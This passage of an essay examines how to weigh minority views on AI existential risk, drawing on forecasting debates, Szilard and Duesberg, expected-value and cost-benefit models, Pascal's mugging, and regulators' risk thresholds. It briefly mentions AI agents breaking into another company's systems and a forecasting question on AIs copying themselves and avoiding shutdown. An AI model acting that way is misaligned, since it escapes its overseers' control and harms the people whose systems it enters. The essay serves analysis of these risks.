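The theories agree that a person may hold firm against people who are not peers on the question. In Christensen's variation on the restaurant case, a friend announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. You may dismiss that answer because nobody's share can exceed the total, a reason that does not rely on your own sum.

A dissenter about AI needs a reason of that kind. Dismissing others as bad judges because they only say 5% assumes the point in dispute. It is better to object that most of them have hardly thought about the subject, because anyone can check this, and it is true of many respondents to the AI Impacts survey. But respondents who had thought a lot about it gave only similar or somewhat higher figures. Someone who says 50% can reasonably ignore those who hadn't, but he still disagrees with a group whose estimates are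 close to 5%.

Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected moral questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally good at judging them. Similarly, someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% probably also disagree about how quickly AI will improve, whether trained systems have aims and how much power intelligence gives, and each will see the other as wrong about nearly everything relevant. This may explain why neither changes their estimate. It doesn't show that either is justified, because two people who were both badly wrong could see each other the same way.

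The best reason to hold a minority view is having evidence that others lack, and we can calculate how strong that evidence must be. The field's credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To justify the difference, someone at 50% needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The latest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, so they can fairly add what happened in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and METR's measurement of faster research. If all of that together were three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, it would raise the field's 5% to about 14%.

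Inside information about a laboratory's unreleased models would justify a smaller departure from the majority view than people might think. Suppose researchers arrive at 5% by giving a 40% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by the deadline, and a 12.5% chance that such an AI would act against people and win. If an employee then sees proof that the AI will exist by the deadline, her estimate rises only to 12.5%. To get to 50%, she would also have to be far more pessimistic than her colleagues about whether it would act against people and win. She can learn little about that from the model's abilities, except that an early arrival leaves less time to prepare.

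### A debate that barely moved anyone

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The institute recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters. Over about two months, each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours reading the others' arguments, discussing them online and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

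The two groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If the groups had treated each other as peers and split the difference, both would have finished at about 12.5%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. Different expectations about the next few years were not the main cause either. One of the best test questions was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups by only about a twentieth, or roughly one percentage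 point.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. That question included milder outcomes, but the answers suggest that much of the dispute was about how soon AI would transform the world. The rest seemed to be more a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from how rarely anything so extreme happens and how slowly the world tends to change. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was worrying enough that others should have to show it was safe.

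The groups agreed least about timing, which makes it harder to justify being sure of a catastrophe by 2031. Participants were also hard to persuade, which is a problem for anyone who expects one good argument to settle the matter. But 22 people are a small sample, and their resistance is unsurprising because the institute chose them for their disagreement. The debate also took place three years before AI agents broke into another company's systems, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

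### Szilard and Duesberg

Dissenters often cite the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". Szilard read about it in the newspaper and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. Physicists in Chicago produced one nine years later. Stuart Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning to AI researchers who are sure that something is impossible.

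Szilard had a good reason to disagree with Rutherford. Rutherford meant firing charged particles at atoms. Atomic nuclei repel these particles, so the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard was thinking of neutrons, which have no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard could accept what Rutherford said about the known methods and still reject his conclusion.

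This doesn't mean that Szilard should have been confident in 1933. He knew of no element that behaved in the required way, and the first ones he tried, beryllium and indium, failed. On 21 December 1938, discouraged, he wrote to the Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, that the patent was no longer worth keeping. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered that neutrons split uranium. When the news reached him in January, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. Perhaps a credence of 10% would have been reasonable at the start. That was enough to justify years of work and far higher than "moonshine" implied.

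Peter Duesberg seemed at least as promising a dissenter. He was a Berkeley virologist and a member of the National Academy of Sciences who specialised in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that drugs, including the medicine given to patients, caused AIDS. His arguments were specific, and his career suffered because he made them.

Good evidence against Duesberg came from people with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. In *Mortality Before and After HIV Infection* (1995), Sarah Darby and colleagues compared British patients with equally severe haemophilia. By the early 1990s, those with HIV were dying at about ten times the rate of those without it. From 1996, new drugs that suppressed the virus sharply cut AIDS deaths. Duesberg did not change his mind. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki,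 put him on an advisory panel, and the government was slow to provide the drugs. In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

An outsider would have struggled to tell that Szilard was right in 1933 and Duesberg was wrong in 1987, since both were capable scientists with a definite argument. They are easier to tell apart by how they responded to evidence against their views. Szilard ran experiments that could have proved him wrong and nearly gave up when they went badly, whereas Duesberg found a way to reconcile each new result with his view. Responding to evidence doesn't guarantee the right answer, and the results that discouraged Szilard were misleading, but a dissenter who does so will usually not stay wrong for thirty years.

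### The dissenters nobody remembers

Szilard is famous because he was right. Suppose that over a century 1,000 scientists confidently reject what nearly all their colleagues believe, and 20 of them turn out to be correct. Historians write about all 20, but about only ten of the 980 who were wrong, because those ten did serious harm or were unusually colourful. A reader who knows only these 30 cases will conclude that confident dissenters are right two times in three, when the true rate is one in fifty.

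Although the numbers are made up, the bias is real, and it also affects how people remember majorities. Everyone who tells the Szilard story knows that Rutherford was wrong. Hardly anyone tells stories about the physicists who, for centuries, have correctly rejected designs for perpetual-motion machines. Sceptics make the opposite selection when they list failed predictions of doom and leave out warnings that people heeded in time.

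Pointing out that experts laughed at Szilard too barely supports a minority view. Experts are about as likely to laugh at someone who is right as at someone who is wrong (a likelihood ratio of about one), and most of the people they laugh at are wrong.

### Checks for a dissenter

The most useful check is to write down in advance what would change your mind, and by how much. Consider a woman who is at 50% for a catastrophe by the end of 2031. She thinks there is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, some company will have AI that carries out its research without people choosing the direction. If that happens, she will go up to 60%. Her credence today has to equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, so if it doesn't happen she must fall to $x$, where

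$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4x = 50\%,$$

which makes $x$ equal to 35%. If she would stay at 50% instead, she has probably decided to believe in the catastrophe whatever happens.

She can also make predictions that will be settled sooner. A person who expects a catastrophe by 2031 should expect many unusual events before then, and can bet on them against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the two can't find anything before 2030 that they would bet on differently, as largely happened in the institute's debate, her dates are based on something other than a better understanding of how AI is progressing.

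Another check is to explain the other side's reasons in a way they would accept as their own, which the economist Bryan Caplan calls an ideological Turing test. Somebody who can explain the researchers' 5% estimate only by cowardice or financial interest has probably not understood it. Failing the test is a bad sign, though passing it doesn't make her right, as the debate showed.

It also helps a dissenter to keep two probability estimates, one based only on the arguments and one that allows for everyone who disagrees with her. She might give the first, say 50%, in a seminar, where repeating the average view would teach nobody anything, and use the second, say 15%, when deciding whether to cash in her pension. This would let many dissenters drop their most extreme claims and continue the work that makes them useful. Szilard, for example, could look for a nuclear chain reaction without being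 sure that one was possible.

Finally, she can trace where her confidence came from. If it rose mainly through talks, group chats and dinners with people who were already worried, she should list the people whose judgement she relies on and check which of them reached their view before meeting the others. She might then find someone who knows the arguments equally well but was not convinced and left the group, and ask that person what she has missed.

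## Whether a small probability is enough to act on

Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening expects it not to happen, but may still have good reason to spend money on preventing it. Economists usually analyze such decisions by comparing the expected values of the possible actions. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

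### What a precaution buys

A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive comes to 83 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. The round figure of 1% keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is higher than the evidence supports for extinction by the end of 2031.

The 83 million measures the size of the problem and leaves out how much any particular measure would help. If a law lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta p$, then

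$$\text{net lives saved} = \Delta p \times 8.3 \text{ billion} - C - D,$$

where $C$ is the number of lives the same money could have saved elsewhere, and $D$ is the number lost because the law delays AI's benefits.

Suppose a law lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, preventing 8.3 million expected deaths. It costs $100 billion, which hospitals could have used to save a million people. It also delays new AI systems by a year. About 60 million people die each year, and if those systems would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, the delay leads to 6 million deaths. The law still saves 1.3 million lives on balance. With a two-year delay, it would lead to 4.7 million more deaths than it prevented. Even with a one-year delay, it would do more harm than good if it lowered the risk only to 0.95%, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

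Measures that delay nothing are much easier to justify. A billion dollars spent on better security at the laboratories might otherwise have saved 10,000 people in hospitals, so it needs to lower the risk by only about one in 830,000. But a measure can also raise the risk, making $\Delta p$ negative, and then it isn't worthwhile even if catastrophe is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would raise the risk.

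### How much an economist would spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies the methods that governments use for ordinary safety rules. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so they would spend up to $1,000 per person to remove a one in 10,000 chance of death. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

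No amount of spending is certain to remove the whole risk from AI, so Jones also needs to know how well the money works. In his model, the best share of income to spend, $s$, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V.$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of extinction, $\eta$ is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The $10 million figure makes $V$ about 180. If $\delta$ is 1% and $\eta$ is a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its GDP.

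The full model gives much larger amounts. In the main case, where Jones gives no weight to future generations, there is a single 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

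| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after five years | 16.9% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1%, for example, the country should spend nothing, since people would gain more from spending the money on other things. By his approximation,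 spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of roughly 0.3%.

The weakest assumption is about how effective the spending would be. Eight percent of American GDP is well over $2 trillion a year, and nobody knows whether safety research could use even a tenth of that well. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number. Jones's estimates are good evidence that a 1% risk would justify serious spending, but they offer little guidance on which projects to fund.

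They also assume that companies will build the AI. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered death rates, since people who would otherwise die of disease have less to lose. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds two possibilities: pausing to work on safety, and economic growth without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because people no longer have to choose between accepting it now and giving up the benefits forever.

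### Pascal's mugging

If people multiply probabilities by stakes, a large enough stake seems to justify anything. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers and asks for Pascal's wallet, promising to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected gain of 100. He can't find a mistake in the calculation, and he hands over the wallet.

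If Pascal had chosen a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Anyone who always follows expected value can therefore be exploited by whoever makes the most extravagant claim. In a later version, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer. He relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future, rather than on magic.

The usual reply is that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. In the United States, people who buy a house with a government-backed mortgage must insure it against flooding if it has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Huw Price makes the same reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, though he accepts that the objection would be reasonable if the probabilities really were tiny.

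This reply is right about the risk itself, but a critic can object that one person's effect on the risk is tiny. A donor who gives $100 to a safety organisation might lower the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. The EA Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* answers that a single vote almost never decides an election either, yet nobody calls voting a mugging. The comparison works because a million donors together might noticeably lower the risk, while a million people handing over their wallets would not make the mugger's story any more likely.

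The objection is much stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If the future could contain 10 quadrillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 10,000 lives, and almost any sacrifice by people alive today would seem justified. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, say that this is why democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's model supports that view, and it avoids the mugging because it puts a limited value on each life and its optimal spending is zero when the risk is low enough.

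### What aviation and nuclear power tolerate

Regulators of dangerous industries have to decide how much risk to accept. The Federal Aviation Administration expects airliner makers to show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft has a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or a 0.05% chance over five years for a single reactor. A 1% chance of human extinction over the same period would be twenty times as high, and damage to a reactor core may not kill anyone.

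Price suggests, as a crude limit, that the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. That risk is roughly one in 10 million, based on about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. But a limit per flight is hard to apply to something that happens once, so it is clearer to compare the risks to one person. Someone who takes ten flights a year for five years has about one chance in 200,000 of being in a serious accident. A 1% chance of extinction would be 2,000 times that risk, and people who never fly would face it too.

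These comparisons make 1% look intolerable, but regulators can set such strict limits partly because the industries are mature. Engineers have decades of data, and airlines can meet the standard at a price passengers will pay. No aircraft in 1910 would have come close to meeting it. Neil Thompson of MIT, who worked on the Delphi study of AI risks, said in the study's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. He is surely right, even under the study's loose definition of catastrophe.

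People do volunteer for risks of around 1%. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Astronauts still wanted to fly, but most of the people whose lives AI might endanger have not agreed to a similar risk.

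Price's general principle is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, but it only helps people decide which risks deserve attention. A risk may be too high to ignore even though no available measure would reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Do high stakes change what one may believe?

Price also says that people who dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who raise it, which makes it sound as if the stakes affect what is reasonable to believe. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument for a view of this kind. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, he says, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much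 more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first test, that an atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

On this view, a scientist who is 99% sure that a new AI system can't cause a catastrophe may not be sure enough to call it safe. But that doesn't justify concluding that the system is dangerous. The scientist can reject both "this is safe" and "this will kill us", and should still assign a 1% probability to a catastrophe.

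Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet to a monkey. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" may be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports a probability instead, each can decide according to what they have to lose.

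Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that there was no satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that his account didn't resemble ordinary science, where physics textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without saying how probable they are.

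Jeffrey's advice suits AI well because people with very different things to lose use the same estimates, but following it completely is difficult. An adviser who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 8% has to decide whether to give a minister the whole range, the middle or the worst case, and each choice may lead to a different policy. Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists in this position in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. Advisers can at least say what they chose and why, so that the minister can disagree.

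Some philosophers go further than Rudner and claim that the stakes affect whether ordinary people's beliefs are justified, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Gao explains in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* that, on this view, the same belief may be justified when a mistake would do little harm and unjustified when it would do great harm. Suppose a man glances at a packet of biscuits and concludes that they contain no nuts. That seems reasonable if he is going to eat them himself. If he is about to give one to a child with a severe nut allergy, defenders of pragmatic encroachment say that the same glance no longer justifies the belief. Their opponents say that his belief is as justified as before, but that he should read the label before acting on it.

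According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026), many philosophers reject the idea that the stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, because only evidence about whether a belief is true can justify it. Wanting something to be true, for example, is no evidence that it is. But the dispute matters less for AI than one might expect, because both sides agree that a man giving food to a child with a nut allergy should check the label, and that the allergy doesn't make the food more likely to contain nuts. Similarly, the stakes can give people a reason to investigate AI further, take precautions and perhaps stop assuming that all will be well, but they can't turn a 1% probability of disaster into 10%.

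Jeffrey made a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if he exists. He said the "faith" in such arguments is a commitment to act in a certain way, not an acceptance that the claim is true.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection to acting on a small probability is that attention is limited. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm. Many researchers share the editorial's concern that frightening talk about the future helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation of what they do now.

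The argument works only if talk of extinction causes people to neglect present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find little evidence that it does in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investment in AI that generates text and images rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Politicians have not obviously lost interest in present harms either. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check these examples.

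Swoboda and colleagues accept that people sometimes have to choose which problem to address. Someone worried about bias might want a company to spend money on cleaning its training data, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover. But many other measures help with both problems. A regulator that can inspect AI companies could look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but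 it didn't consistently make them less concerned about bias, false information or job losses. Every group considered these present harms more likely than an existential catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about existential threats distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

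The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. But reading five headlines is very different from reading years of news coverage, and public opinion is only part of the worry. A foundation can't spend the same money on research into both AI takeover and biased hiring software, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings about extinction have moved money or parliamentary time away from present harms.

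### A voter, a researcher and a saver

Three people with the same credence may reasonably respond to it in different ways. A voter might have one chance in 10 million of deciding a close national election. If her preferred candidate's policies would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, her vote is worth

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 0.001 \times 8.3 \text{ billion} = 0.83$$

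expected lives. That is a lot for an hour's effort. But she has to know which candidate would lower the risk. If she is only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would raise the risk by as much as the right one would lower it, the value falls to about 0.17. The candidates may also differ on health care or war, where she can judge the effects of their policies with more confidence. The danger from AI is a good reason to ask candidates what they would do about it, but rarely a good enough reason to ignore everything else.

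A researcher choosing a job can affect the risk more. If 10,000 safety researchers together lowered it by 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths, or 830 each. The next person to join would probably achieve less, because others are already doing the most useful work, but even a tenth as much would prevent 83 expected deaths. How good she is at the job matters as much as the exact probability she assigns to catastrophe. If her employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as capable, she adds only the difference between them. Her work might also mainly help her employer release more powerful systems sooner. Since she can't be sure of any of this, a job that teaches useful skills and that she can leave after a year or two is safer than one that makes sense only if catastrophe is near.

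The saver's decision is different because stopping his pension contributions would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It depends only on how likely he is to use the money, not on the eight billion lives at stake. If he is 35 and saves $1,000 at 4% a year above inflation, he will have about $3,240 at 65. A 2% chance that a catastrophe makes the money useless lowers the expected amount to about $3,180, a 15% chance lowers it to about $2,760, and even a 50% chance leaves about $1,620. An American of his age already has roughly a one in seven chance of dying before 65 from ordinary causes, and few people consider that a reason not to save.

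Wrongly spending his savings would also be worse for him than wrongly keeping them. If he saves and the world ends in 2031, he will have missed a few years of slightly better holidays, whereas he may be poor for decades if he spends everything and the world doesn't end. In less extreme futures, AI might make everyone so rich that he doesn't need a pension, or it might take his job and leave him needing his savings more than ever. Someone who thinks catastrophe is highly probable might sensibly take a long-planned trip this year instead of in 2035, but he should probably pay for it without emptying his pension.
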